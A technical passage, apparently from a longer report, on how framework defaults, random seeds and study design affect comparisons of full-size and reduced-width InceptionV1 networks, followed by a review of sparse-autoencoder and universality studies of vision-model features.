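| Constant added to the variance in batch normalisation | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
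| Share of the old running average that batch normalisation keeps at each update | 99% | 90% |
| Range of starting weights in a convolutional layer | $\pm\sqrt{6/(\text{inputs} + \text{outputs})}$ | $\pm\sqrt{1/\text{inputs}}$ |
| Shrinking an image | No smoothing | torchvision's resizing step smooths first |

**Normalisation constants.** Caffe's documentation gives a third set of defaults for its local response layer, $\alpha$ = 1 and $\beta$ = 0.75, and like PyTorch, Caffe divides $\alpha$ by the window size. A user who relies on defaults can therefore get three different layers from three frameworks. In the earlier example, with squares adding up to 100,000, TensorFlow's defaults divide the activation by 316, while PyTorch's, with a window of 11, divide it by 1.6.

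**Padding.** A 7-by-7 filter applied at 112 positions, two pixels apart, covers 229 pixels in each dimension, so a 224-pixel image needs five pixels of padding. TensorFlow adds two at the top and left and three at the bottom and right. Padding every side by three pixels gives an output of the same size, but moves each filter position one pixel up and to the left. If five successive layers halve the grid and each shifts its filters by one position on its input grid, the total shift is 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 pixels. That is almost a whole grid position in the last layers, where positions are 32 pixels apart. The shift makes little difference to which units respond to an image, but it would lower the correlations between two networks if their grids are compared position by position.

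During training, batch normalisation subtracts each unit's average over the current batch of images and divides by the square root of its variance plus a small constant. This constant defaults to 0.001 in TensorFlow and 0.00001 in PyTorch. The difference hardly matters for a unit with a variance of 1, but for a weak unit with a variance of 0.0001, PyTorch's default makes the output about 3.2 times larger than TensorFlow's. Torchvision's GoogLeNet avoids this difference by setting the constant to 0.001.

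The layer keeps running averages of these statistics for use after training. After 100 updates, the arbitrary starting value still makes up 37% of the average with TensorFlow's default and almost nothing with PyTorch's. This matters for small experiments, because a short training run on few images may have only a few hundred updates. Both frameworks call the setting "momentum", but in TensorFlow it is the share kept from the old average, and in PyTorch it is the share taken from the new batch. Copying 0.99 from TensorFlow to PyTorch therefore makes the running average depend almost entirely on the last batch.

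**Starting weights.** In the table, "inputs" means the filter's area times the number of input channels, and "outputs" means its area times the number of output channels. InceptionV1's first layer has 7-by-7 filters, three input channels and 64 output channels. Its starting weights lie within ±0.043 with TensorFlow's default and ±0.082 with PyTorch's. Halving the width to 32 output channels widens TensorFlow's range to ±0.059 but leaves PyTorch's unchanged. The choice of framework could therefore alter the apparent effect of scale.

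Even within PyTorch, the starting weights may depend on the release. The source code for PyTorch's GoogLeNet contains a warning that future releases will change how these weights are set, so two people who train the same narrow network with different releases may not be running the same experiment.

Resizing a photograph from 224 pixels to 32 turns each 7-by-7 block of pixels into a single one. Without smoothing, the usual method reads at most four of the 49 pixels in each block, which can turn fine stripes into broad ones. If the stripes repeat every six pixels, sampling every seventh pixel produces false stripes that repeat every 42 pixels of the original. A network trained on such images could develop detectors for broad stripes that were never in the photographs. Smoothing the photograph before resizing it removes the fine stripes and leaves nearly plain grey.

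### Defaults in the visualisation program

Lucent, the program that makes the pictures, also has default settings. According to its tutorial, before each step it pads the image by 12 pixels, then randomly shifts it by up to 8 pixels, rescales it by up to 10%, rotates it by up to 10 degrees and shifts it again by up to 4 pixels. *Feature Visualization* lists shifts twice as large but half as much rescaling and rotation. Two people who "used the default method" may therefore have used different settings. PyTorch itself doesn't cause this difference, since anyone can enter the published values in Lucent.

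Some defaults depend on each other. In the tutorial, the visualisation fails when all the random changes are switched off but the starting noise stays at its very faint default. Stronger starting noise fixes this. According to the tutorial, users will sometimes get a plain grey image. A researcher who sees more grey images from a narrow network should try stronger noise in both networks before concluding that the narrow one has more inactive units.

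## How to separate the effect of scale from that of the framework

Suppose someone trains a half-width InceptionV1 in PyTorch, visualises its units with Lucent, and finds the images less clear than the published ones from the full-size TensorFlow network. Either the smaller width or the framework could be responsible, because both changed at once. Training more small PyTorch networks won't show which, since each differs from the reference network in both width and framework.

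The remedy is to train large networks in PyTorch and small ones in TensorFlow as well, which completes a factorial design.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose someone trains several networks of each kind and measures their average similarity to the reference network on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | TensorFlow | PyTorch |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Small | 0.62 | 0.50 |

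The large TensorFlow networks score 0.80 instead of 1 because they were trained from different seeds. The baseline for a small network should therefore be 0.80, since retrained full-size networks score no higher.

Shrinking the network changes the score by 0.62 − 0.80 = −0.18 in TensorFlow and by 0.50 − 0.74 = −0.24 in PyTorch, so the average effect of scale is −0.21. Switching from TensorFlow to PyTorch changes the score by −0.06 for large networks and −0.12 for small ones, an average of −0.09. The effect of scale is 0.06 stronger in PyTorch, and this difference is the interaction between scale and framework. The frameworks' default starting weights could cause such an interaction, because narrowing the network affects them differently.

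The usual comparison uses only the 0.80 for the large TensorFlow networks and the 0.50 for the small PyTorch ones, and treats the whole difference of −0.30 as an effect of scale. But if the large PyTorch networks had also scored 0.50 and the small TensorFlow ones 0.80, the same difference would have been due entirely to the framework.

Someone who only wants to know about scale can train both sizes in one framework. The full design is for finding out whether the answer depends on the framework, or how much the framework contributed to an earlier mixed comparison. It has four steps:

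1. Load the same weights in both frameworks and compare the activations, layer by layer, on identical inputs.
2. Train the same architecture in both frameworks from identical starting weights.
3. Train large and small networks in each framework, with several seeds.
4. Make all the feature visualisations with one calibrated procedure.

### Checking the port

The first check, which software engineers call differential testing, is to load the original weights into the rebuilt network and compare its outputs with the original's. *An Experience Report on Machine Learning Reproducibility* (2021) recommends this check and warns against relying on training accuracy alone, because training is random and can give different results in two frameworks even when the code is right.

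Comparing the final outputs shows whether there is a mistake, and comparing every layer shows where it is. For layer $l$, one can calculate

$$e_l = \frac{\lVert A_l^{\text{TF}} - A_l^{\text{PT}} \rVert}{\lVert A_l^{\text{TF}} \rVert}$$

where $A_l^{\text{TF}}$ and $A_l^{\text{PT}}$ are the layer's activations in TensorFlow and PyTorch. (The two frameworks usually store the dimensions of these grids in a different order, so one of them needs rearranging first.) With ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, rounding should leave $e_l$ far below 0.001. If it jumps to 0.2 at one layer, the mistake is probably there, even though every later layer will be wrong too. The test images should include busy photographs and some feature visualisations, because an error like the one in Lucent's normalisation hardly shows in plain images.

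Accuracy is a less sensitive check. *An Empirical Study towards Characterizing Deep Learning Development and Deployment* (2019) converted trained TensorFlow networks to other frameworks. Most kept their accuracy, but a ResNet-20 fell from 82.66% to 74.35% in Microsoft's CNTK. An accuracy test would catch a mistake of that size, but a smaller mistake could alter some units in a middle layer without changing many of the network's answers.

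Comparing a single training step is also useful because it tests the optimiser and the training behaviour of batch normalisation, which a comparison of finished networks leaves out. Given the same weights and the same batch of images, both versions should produce nearly the same gradients and updated weights.

### Training from identical starting weights

Copying the starting weights from one framework to the other removes the difference between their default initialisations. Even if the frameworks are equivalent, the two training runs won't end with nearly identical networks.

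Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained a 14-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 twice, changing only one weight in the first layer by the smallest amount that a 32-bit number allows. After three passes through the data, one network classified 41.27% of the test images correctly and the other 30.85%. Both ended at about 90%. They repeated this 100 times, changing a random weight each time, and pairs of finished networks still disagreed on 10.6% of the test images. Pairs disagreed on 10.7% when the starting weights, the image order and every other source of randomness varied.

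Rounding differences between TensorFlow and PyTorch are at least as large as that change to one weight, so they should have the same effect. Rounding can also have this effect within a single framework. *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (2020) trained a ResNet-50 with the same seed 50 times and attributed between 74% and 87% of the standard deviation in its scores to GPU arithmetic.

Comparing a single TensorFlow network with a single PyTorch network trained from the same starting weights therefore reveals very little about the effect of the framework. The comparison needs a control, such as a second TensorFlow run from the same starting weights with a tiny change to one of them. If TensorFlow–PyTorch pairs differ no more than TensorFlow–TensorFlow pairs, the experiment has detected no effect of the framework.

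Starting the two runs from a partly trained network might make the test more sensitive. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) found that changing a single weight at the start of training made two otherwise identical ResNets diverge, and that reordering the units to align the networks did not undo the divergence. The same changes had much less effect when made 0.5% of the way through training. One could therefore train for a while in TensorFlow, copy the weights and the optimiser's state to PyTorch, and continue in both.

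However, rounding differences recur at every step, while Kwok and colleagues made only one change. Summers and Dinneen found that accuracy varied nearly as much when they introduced randomness only after 50 of 500 passes as when it was present from the start. Starting late would also miss any effect that the framework has early in training.

*CrossedWires* (Zvyagin, Brettin and colleagues, 2021), the largest published comparison of PyTorch and TensorFlow, trained 1,200 pairs of networks on CIFAR-10, one of each pair in each framework. Both networks in a pair had the same architecture and settings, but each began from its framework's default starting weights. The median difference in accuracy was 8.4 percentage points for VGG16, 4.2 for ResNet50 and 5.6 for DenseNet121. With one group of settings, VGG16 reached 78.2% in TensorFlow and 10.0% in PyTorch, which is no better than guessing. With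 another, it reached 75.6% in PyTorch and 10.0% in TensorFlow.

These figures overstate the usual effect of the framework, because the program that chose the settings was searching for large differences. Zvyagin and colleagues also trained each network only once, from seed 0, so they can't tell how much two PyTorch runs would have differed with the same unstable settings. Even the ready-made architectures differed until the researchers removed an extra pooling layer from PyTorch's VGG16, which had enlarged the network by about 100 million weights.

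For VGG16, the setting with the most influence on the gap was epsilon, a small constant that stops the Adam optimiser from dividing by zero. The two frameworks place it differently in Adam's formula. In PyTorch, each weight moves in proportion to

$$\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v} + \varepsilon}$$

where $\hat m$ is a running average of the weight's gradient and $\hat v$ is a running average of the squared gradient. TensorFlow's version is equivalent to

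$$\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v} + \varepsilon / \sqrt{1 - \beta_2^{\,t}}}$$

at step $t$, with $\beta_2$ normally 0.999. At the first step, TensorFlow in effect uses an epsilon 32 times as large as PyTorch's. After 1,000 steps, it is 1.26 times as large. This doesn't matter when epsilon is tiny, as it usually is, but Zvyagin and colleagues tried values up to 1. The difference may explain part of the gap, though they did not test this.

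CrossedWires is the closest published study to the two-by-two design. It compares frameworks but not different sizes of one architecture, and nobody seems to have published an experiment that varies both.

### How much networks differ by seed alone

An effect of scale or framework can be detected only if it is larger than the difference between two networks that vary only in their seeds.

*Individual differences among deep neural network models* (Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues, 2020) measured this floor for ten copies of a nine-layer network. The copies were trained on the same CIFAR-10 images in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. Their accuracies were all between 84.4% and 85.9%.

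For each network, the researchers measured how differently a layer responded to every pair of 1,000 test images, which gave 499,500 distances. They then correlated the distances from two networks and squared the result. The networks agreed closely in the first layer, but by the last convolutional layer they shared only 44% of the variation in distances. For a second CIFAR-10 architecture, the shared variation fell only to 71%. For AlexNet trained on ImageNet, the lowest figure was 62%, in the first fully connected layer.

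Changing the starting weights affected the networks about as much as training on a completely separate set of photographs of the same classes. The networks mostly agreed on how the classes relate to each other (88% shared variation in the last layer of the nine-layer network) but differed more in how they arranged individual images within a class. Comparisons of fine distinctions, such as between two kinds of dog, will therefore be noisier than comparisons of broad ones.

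Narrow networks differ from one another more than wide ones do. Summers and Dinneen trained their 14-layer ResNet at seven widths, with 30 to 100 networks at each. The table shows how networks of the same width differed.

| Width, relative to the standard network | Standard deviation of accuracy, in points | Test images on which two networks disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.86 | 40.8% |
| 0.25 | 0.59 | 25.9% |
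| 0.5 | 0.33 | 15.8% |
| 1 | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| 2 | 0.13 | 7.1% |
| 4 | 0.14 | 5.0% |
| 8 | 0.13 | 3.8% |

Wider networks also make fewer mistakes, which leaves less room for disagreement, so Summers and Dinneen can't tell whether width itself is responsible. In *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, Coakley and Gundersen (2026) ran 186 experiments with 100 seeds each and found that larger image classifiers had fewer outliers but no less spread. They compared modern ResNets and vision transformers but tested nothing like an eighth-width network. For a half-width InceptionV1, measuring the spread at both sizes is safer than assuming that either result applies.

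The floor also depends on the layer. Kornblith and colleagues found that networks with different seeds became more similar as they got wider, and that this similarity levelled off at a smaller width in early layers than in later ones. Halving the width could therefore make the later layers less consistent across seeds without affecting the consistency of the early ones.

How much difference the seed alone appears to make also depends on the similarity measure. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) compared copies of BERT, a language model, that differed only in their seeds. One version of canonical correlation analysis could show a larger difference between the same layer in two copies than between layers several apart in one copy. CKA was much less sensitive to the seed.

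A clear way to present the floor is to report the similarity within each group of networks beside the similarity between groups. *Vision CNNs trained to estimate spatial latents learned similar ventral-stream-aligned representations* (2024) does this for networks trained on different tasks. In a comparison of scale, the within-group figures would be the average similarity between pairs of large networks and between pairs of small ones.

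### What to hold equal

Large and small networks learn at different rates and usually end with different accuracies, so a comparison between them can't hold everything equal. Each choice of what to hold equal leads to a different question.

| Held equal | Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Do networks that are equally good at the task have the same features? | The small network may never catch up, and stopping the large one early changes its features. |
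| Training steps | What does each network learn from the same number of updates? | One network may have finished learning while the other is still improving. |
| Images seen | What does each network learn from the same amount of data? | A network with smaller batches gets more updates. |
| Computation | Which features does a fixed budget buy? | A half-width network can process about four times as many images. |
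| Learning rate | What happens if one changes the width and nothing else? | The rate may suit one width better than the other. |
| Tuning effort | How do the sizes compare when each is trained well? | Each kind of network needs its own search. |

Matching networks on accuracy rules out the explanation that the small network is worse at the task. Gilboa and Gur-Ari compared narrow and wide networks that were nearly equal in accuracy, but they note that they did not tune settings such as the learning rate, and that doing so might have improved the wide networks. The accuracies may have matched partly because the settings were not the best ones for the wide networks.

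Stopping the large network early might also make it resemble a small one for reasons unrelated to size. Mehrer and colleagues found that their copies were most alike after the first pass through the data and then grew apart as accuracy rose. The stopping point also varies because, according to the *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019), runs with identical settings but different seeds can need different numbers of passes to reach the same accuracy.

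Choosing seeds whose accuracies match to a fraction of a percentage point has little benefit. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) found that the errors of networks from repeated runs look roughly independent. If so, a network that is slightly more accurate than another on one set of test images may not be more accurate on a different set.

Networks trained for the same number of steps have seen the same number of images only if they used the same batch size. With 50,000 images, 500 passes take about 49,000 steps in batches of 512 and about 195,000 in batches of 128. People often reduce the batch size when they move to a smaller graphics processor, which increases the number of steps even if the stated number of passes stays the same. Vyas and colleagues avoided this in their main comparison by training every width on the same images.

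As with network sizes, the researcher can use one learning rate in both frameworks or tune it separately in each. Sharing a rate shows what happens when someone copies the settings along with the network, while separate tuning shows whether the framework matters to someone who uses it well. The two approaches can give very different results, since the VGG16 settings that worked in one framework sometimes failed completely in the other. If the researcher tunes the large TensorFlow networks carefully and reuses their settings everywhere else, the other three groups are at a disadvantage, which could look like an effect of both scale and framework. Giving each group the same number of tuning trials avoids this. Parameterisations such as μP reduce the tuning needed, because one learning rate can then be used for several widths.

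The researcher should choose the criterion before seeing the results, to avoid picking the criterion that gives the clearest result. Copies saved during training make it easy to report the other comparisons as well.

### Making the pictures in one framework

Once the port has passed the layer-by-layer check, the researcher can move every trained network into one framework and make all the visualisations there. The framework used for training can still affect the results, but the visualisation software no longer varies. The researcher still needs to calibrate the visualisation settings for each network.

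One can test whether the visualisation software matters by making pictures of the same trained network with Lucid in TensorFlow and Lucent in PyTorch, using the same settings and several starting images. Any consistent difference must then come from the software. Whoever judges the pictures shouldn't know which of the four groups each one belongs to.

### How many seeds and units

Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the similarity score between networks that differ only in seed, and let $n$ be the number of networks in each of the four groups. If $\sigma$ is the same in every group, the standard errors are

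$$\text{SE}_{\text{average}} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \text{SE}_{\text{interaction}} = \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The first applies to the average effects of scale and of the framework. The interaction between them is noisier because it is a difference between two differences. A real effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% threshold, or somewhat larger when there are few networks.

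The table gives the approximate number of seeds per group if $\sigma$ is 0.04, which is another invented figure.

| Size of the effect | Seeds per group to detect an average effect | Seeds per group to detect an interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3 | 6 |
| 0.06 | 5 | 15 |
| 0.03 | 15 | 57 |

In the invented example, three seeds per group would be enough to detect the effects of scale (−0.21) and framework (−0.09). Detecting the interaction of 0.06 would take about 15 seeds per group, or 60 networks in all. If $\sigma$ were 0.08, most of these seed counts would roughly quadruple.

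The real $\sigma$ has to come from a pilot experiment. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (2025) checked whether eight runs of a ResNet-50 were enough by training 80 more. The average accuracy was 57.3% in the first set and 58.0% in the second, with a standard deviation of about 3 points in both, so eight runs gave a good estimate there. That standard deviation is more than ten times what Summers and Dinneen found on CIFAR-10. The tasks and networks differ, but the gap suggests that networks trained on very little data may need many more seeds.

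Coakley and Gundersen report that most studies use three to ten runs, and that the results often don't follow a bell curve. With three runs, one unusual network can shift the average substantially, so showing every network's score helps.

The groups can be different sizes. For a fixed amount of compute, the comparison is most precise when the number of networks in each group is proportional to $\sigma/\sqrt{c}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's scores and $c$ is the compute needed to train one network. A half-width network takes about a quarter as much compute as a full-size one. If the standard deviation of its scores is also 1.27 times as large, as for the accuracies in Summers and Dinneen's table, the best ratio is about 2.5 small networks for every large one.

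Measuring more units does not replace training more networks. If a researcher scores $u$ units in each of $n$ networks, the variance of the group's average is

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{unit}}^2}{n u}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{unit}}$ is the standard deviation between units in one network. Suppose $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ is 0.04 and $\sigma_{\text{unit}}$ is 0.25. Scoring 500 units in one network gives a standard error of 0.042, and scoring 100 units in each of five networks gives 0.021. Even with unlimited units, one network can't get below 0.04. About 100 units per network is a reasonable choice with these figures, since going from 100 to 400 only reduces the error for each network from 0.047 to 0.042. Using the same reference units in all four groups helps too, because some units are easier to match than others.

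Ten networks make 45 pairs, but each network appears in nine of them, so the pairs are not 45 independent measurements. Mehrer and colleagues recommend treating networks like the participants in a psychology experiment and basing conclusions on the group.

The choice of test images also adds uncertainty to the scores. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) compared networks with scans of human brains, using five seeds for each training method. For one brain region, the scores' standard deviations across seeds were 0.002 or less, but the uncertainty from the choice of images was much larger and left the ranking of the methods unresolved. Recalculating the scores on many random resamples of the images shows whether this uncertainty also leaves a comparison between network sizes unresolved.

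Researchers can partly separate the two causes without training a group of large PyTorch networks. In the invented example, the small networks' scores differ by −0.12 between frameworks. Subtracting that from the original −0.30 gives an effect of scale in TensorFlow of −0.18. This doesn't show whether scale has a different effect in PyTorch, and it still requires at least one new large TensorFlow network to supply the 0.80.

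## Which published findings have been repeated in other networks

A researcher can repeat a finding about InceptionV1 by analysing the published weights again. That checks the original analysis, but the finding could still be an accident of one training run. Training the same design from new random weights tests for this, and looking for the feature in a network of another design tests universality. A half-width InceptionV1 differs from the original in both weights and design, so results from other networks, especially small ones, are the most relevant to someone using it.

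Most published repeats use either the original weights or networks much larger than InceptionV1. Nobody seems to have trained InceptionV1 from several seeds and searched each copy for the published units one by one. Li and colleagues came closest when they compared four networks similar to AlexNet and found that many middle-layer units had no close match.

### The original weights, analysed again

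*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* applied sparse autoencoders to the network's first five layers, which end with mixed3b. Its author, Liv Gorton, sampled activations at ten positions in each ImageNet image, favouring positions with large activations because most of the others show only background. If $x$ is the list of activations at one position, the autoencoder approximates it as

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

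where $b$ is constant, $d_i$ is a direction, and $f_i(x)$ is how active that direction is. Training reduces the error of this approximation plus a penalty, $\lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\lVert d_i \rVert$, which keeps most directions inactive. In mixed3b, Gorton used only the 96 units of the 5-by-5 branch and gave the autoencoder eight directions per unit, or 768 in all.

Gorton then tested these directions with drawn curves, as the Circuits researchers had tested units. Some directions closely matched the published curve detectors, and others responded most strongly to orientations that no single unit covers. This confirms that the published family is real and shows that it was incomplete. The number of curve detectors in the network is still unsettled, because if the layer represents a curve's angle continuously, as *Structuring Sparsity* argued, an autoencoder with more directions could divide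 the same range into more pieces.

Unit 359 in mixed3b responds to curves at two very different orientations, which made it a natural candidate for superposition. The autoencoder split it mainly into three directions, one for each curve and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with larger values of $\lambda$. As $\lambda$ rose, the highest activation of the direction for both curves fell, and those of the two single-curve directions rose. This trend supports Gorton's suspicion, but it also shows that the features an autoencoder finds depend on the researcher's choice of $\lambda$.

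The method also clarified some units unrelated to curves. The Circuits researchers had been unable to categorise unit 44 in the second layer. The autoencoder divided it into detectors for edges, colour contrasts and gradual changes in brightness. It also split a unit in mixed3b that prefers boundaries with fur on one side into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one. Gorton calls the paper a very early report and gives examples like these without measuring how often the method succeeds.

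Gorton later corrected the paper's assumption that a feature was likely to stay in the branch with the most suitable filter size. The original experiments used one branch of each module for that reason, but results from the whole-module autoencoder described earlier contradicted the assumption. The features already found remain valid, but an autoencoder trained on one branch will miss some other features. A search of a reduced-scale InceptionV1 should therefore cover whole modules, to avoid wrongly concluding that a feature is missing.

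### Whether branches specialise

The correction is relevant to a 2021 Circuits thread article by Voss and colleagues, which, according to Gorton, found that the curve detectors of mixed3b are concentrated in its 5-by-5 branch. Using a whole-module autoencoder, Gorton also found curve features concentrated there, but found that specialisation is a matter of degree. In preliminary experiments, mixed4e looked similar to mixed3b, while in mixed5b only a small fraction of features were concentrated in the 5-by-5 branch.

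*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) examined the modules from mixed4a to mixed4e. The autoencoders covered whole modules, with 16 directions per unit and exactly 32 active at a time. Voss and colleagues had guessed that the 5-by-5 branch of mixed4a specialises in complex geometric shapes, and Bozoukov's examples fit that guess. In mixed4b, the same branch seemed to favour animals in particular poses or positions, and in mixed4d it favoured particular kinds of animal. Colour features in mixed4d were mostly in a 1-by-1 branch.

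Bozoukov calls one feature in mixed4c specialised because about 40% of its "total norm" lies in the 5-by-5 branch. That branch has 64 of the module's 512 units. A direction that gave every unit equal weight would have 12.5% of its squared length there. But it would have

$$\sqrt{\frac{64}{512}} \approx 35\%$$

of its length there, and the paper doesn't specify which of these it measured. If it measured length, 40% is hardly more than an even spread. The 80% that Gorton found for the most concentrated features of mixed3b is clearer, since an even spread there would give 20% or 45%, depending on the calculation.

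Bozoukov gives examples rather than a full classification. ImageNet contains so many animals that every branch probably has some animal features, so finding them in one branch is weak evidence that the branch specialises in them. Bozoukov made the visualisations with Lucent and doesn't mention correcting Lucent's normalisation error, so the two papers may not have studied exactly the same network. Neither paper shows how a narrower network would divide features among its branches.

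### Early features in other classifiers

The Circuits researchers sorted the 1,056 units of the first five layers into families and reported that the same families seem to recur in other vision models. In every model they examined, the first layer consisted mostly of colour-contrast detectors and Gabor filters, which respond to light and dark stripes at a particular angle. Researchers already knew this about first layers, but the team was surprised to find that families in later layers recurred too.

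The first-layer claim is easy to verify because those filters act directly on pixels, so one can look at the weights. The evidence for later layers is much more informal. The researchers grouped units by judgement, called the families ad hoc, and gave many units only a few minutes of attention. They left open how far the same families form across models. Some families are so broad that finding them again is weak evidence. Almost any image classifier will have a few units that someone could call texture detectors, but a set of curve detectors that covers most orientations is much less likely to be a coincidence.

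InceptionV1 is an odd standard for comparison, even for first-layer filters. The Circuits researchers found its first-layer filters messier than those of other models and thought the training signal had probably not reached the early layers very well. TF-Slim's separately trained version, which uses batch normalisation, has crisper filters. A small network trained with modern methods might therefore have cleaner edge detectors than InceptionV1 for reasons unrelated to its size.

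The researchers did not compare the models by size. Their observations suggest that edge and colour detectors are worth looking for in a small network, but do not show how small a network can be before later families disappear.

### Curves in vision transformers

In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (NeurIPS 2025), Kim, Kim and colleagues tested whether such features also form in networks without convolutions. A vision transformer keeps a list of numbers for each patch of the image, and every layer adds its output to those numbers. They trained sparse autoencoders on these lists at every layer of three models: DINOv2, CLIP, and a transformer trained with class labels.

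The researchers annotated 200 features per layer, about 6,600 in all, and checked one another's descriptions. In a separate test, the researchers and 16 people from outside the field judged features and single units without knowing which was which. Both groups found the features easier to interpret in every layer. Early layers mostly had features for colours and lines, and later layers had features for objects and their parts.

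The second layer of the transformer trained with labels had curve detectors. Kim and colleagues measured how strongly each detector responded to curves at different angles, as the Circuits researchers had done for InceptionV1. These measurements are better evidence of a match than similar-looking visualisations. Each detector preferred a particular angle, and together they covered the full range.

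The researchers also examined how the transformer builds one of its curve detectors, using gradients to estimate how much each feature in one layer affects features in the next. Colour contrasts contributed to a line detector, which contributed to a simple curve detector, which helped to form a more complex one. InceptionV1 also builds curve detectors from lines, so the two networks seem to build this feature in the same way. The detailed comparison covers only one circuit, though.

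Other features reflected the transformer's design. One detector for L-shaped corners did not respond when the corner was split between patches. Convolutional filters don't depend on a patch grid in this way. The transformer also had position detectors, which responded to particular rows, columns or patches and together covered the whole image. Language models have similar detectors that track a word's position in a text.

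The circuit analysis used ViT-B/16, which has about 86 million weights, nearly 13 times as many as InceptionV1. The study is therefore good evidence that curve detectors don't require convolutions, but it gives no evidence that they appear in small networks. Kim and colleagues found their curve detectors as directions from an autoencoder rather than as single units, which is another reason to search a narrow network for directions as well as units.

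### Concepts and circuits shared by large models

Thasarathan and colleagues used their joint autoencoder to look for features shared by DinoV2, SigLIP and a standard vision transformer. It uses one list of 6,144 entries for all three models, and more than 1,000 of these were active about equally often in each. A second large group was active mostly in two of the three. Few entries were active almost exclusively in one model.

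The models were less similar in which image patches activated an entry. On average, 34% of an entry's activations in SigLIP coincided with activations in both other models, as did 33% of those in the standard transformer and 27% of those in DinoV2. For roughly the 100 most important entries, the overlap was between 50% and 80%. A core of the shared features therefore activated similarly across the models, but many others did not.

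The shared entries included curves, crosses, bolts, and dog faces without the eyes. DinoV2 also had its own entries for lines converging towards a vanishing point and for tilted views. When the researchers visualised the same entry for each model, DinoV2's simple shapes and textures tended to appear at a larger scale.

Thasarathan and colleagues conclude that the most important features are also the most universal. Among features that were active in all the models at once at least 1,000 times, the correlation between importance and the number of joint activations was 0.89. But their measure of importance depends on a feature's average activation, and features that are active more often tend to have both a higher average and more joint activations. Part of the correlation may therefore come from frequency alone. Comparing importance with the proportion of a feature's activations that are joint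 would reduce this problem.

Two models can share features but use them differently to reach an answer. In *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* (ICML 2026), Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues therefore compared circuits that run through many layers. For each pair of large vision models, they trained a substitute network that reproduces both models' computations with one set of sparse features. They then found the features each model needed to recognise a class and kept those that both needed.

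For each pair of models, a few hundred shared features preserved 89% to 98% of the full circuits' accuracy in both models. Several hundred other features existed in both models but were part of only one model's circuit. In one experiment, the researchers moved a class from one model to another without training the second model further. This is stronger evidence of shared computation than a similarity score, because the transferred circuit had to work in the second model.

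The percentages compare the shared circuit with the full circuit, which is an approximation of the original model. Joint training also rewards shared features, as in the earlier autoencoder. Both studies used only ready-made models, and the circuit study chose large ones, so neither shows whether a small network would share these features or circuits. Training the same kind of substitute for both InceptionV1 and a half-width copy of it would show which features the copy had kept and which of those it still used to recognise a class.

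### A comparison of 162 models

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, included some networks small enough to be relevant here. They compared 162 models using 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object. For each model, they took the activations of the layer just before the output and calculated how similar every pair of photographs looked to the model. If $z_i$ and $z_j$ are its activations for two photographs, the similarity is

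$$S_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert z_i - z_j \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. As with CKA, the layers can have different widths. The researchers then approximated it as

$$S \approx W W^{\mathsf T}$$

where $W$ has one row per photograph, 50 columns and no negative numbers. Each column is a dimension that groups certain photographs together, such as pictures of food.

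To see how widely a dimension recurs, the researchers paired the 50 dimensions of one model one to one with the 50 of each other model. A dimension's universality is the average squared cosine between it and its partners, corrected for chance by shuffling the photographs. The highest score was 0.54. The practical ceiling is about 0.84, because repeated runs of the method on the same model typically agreed only to that extent. Untrained networks scored close to zero.

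Universal dimensions were much easier for people to interpret. Participants looked at the 64 photographs with the highest values on each of 1,059 representative dimensions. They found no clear theme in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal ones. Researchers who compare networks by eye and examine only the features they can interpret will therefore tend to select the ones that recur and overestimate how much the networks have in common.

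The most universal dimensions usually grouped kinds of object, whereas the interpretable dimensions found in only one model mostly reflected appearance, such as colour or texture. The main scores come from the end of each network, so they don't contradict the recurrence of edge and colour detectors in early layers, and they can't show whether a small network has curve detectors. The method also can't separate features stored in superposition.

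#### Model size

A model's average universality was almost uncorrelated with its number of weights ($r = 0.08$) or, among the 101 models compared, with its accuracy on ImageNet. The collection includes GoogLeNet, several networks designed for phones, and SqueezeNet, which has about 1.2 million weights. This comparison is therefore the most direct evidence that a small network can share high-level features with much larger ones.

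With 162 models, however, a correlation of 0.08 is compatible with a true value from about −0.08 to 0.23, so size could still have a modest benefit. The models also differ in design, data and training method, any of which could hide an effect of size. Engineers designed SqueezeNet and the phone networks to work well with few weights, whereas a half-width InceptionV1 is a large design made narrower. A correlation across the whole collection is also weak evidence about the smallest models. Mahner and colleagues have published the dimensions for every model, so others could examine the small ones separately.

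#### Training data

Adding training data made no clear difference to universality. Six models trained on the larger ImageNet-21K collection scored about the same as six similar models trained on standard ImageNet. Seven CLIP models with the same design but trained on different collections of web images also had similar scores.

Narrower training had a larger effect. The study included 25 ResNet-50 networks from a project called Taskonomy, all trained on the same images but for different tasks. Their average universality ranged from 0.05 to 0.12 depending on the group of tasks, compared with a median of 0.22 for all models. A network trained to remove noise from images scored lowest, and one trained to classify objects scored highest.

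Mahner and colleagues attribute the low scores to narrow training tasks. The training images may matter too, since even the group trained to recognise objects and scenes scored well below the overall median. In another set of four networks that differed only in their data, the one trained only on faces scored 0.056, while those trained on varied objects scored between 0.102 and 0.106.

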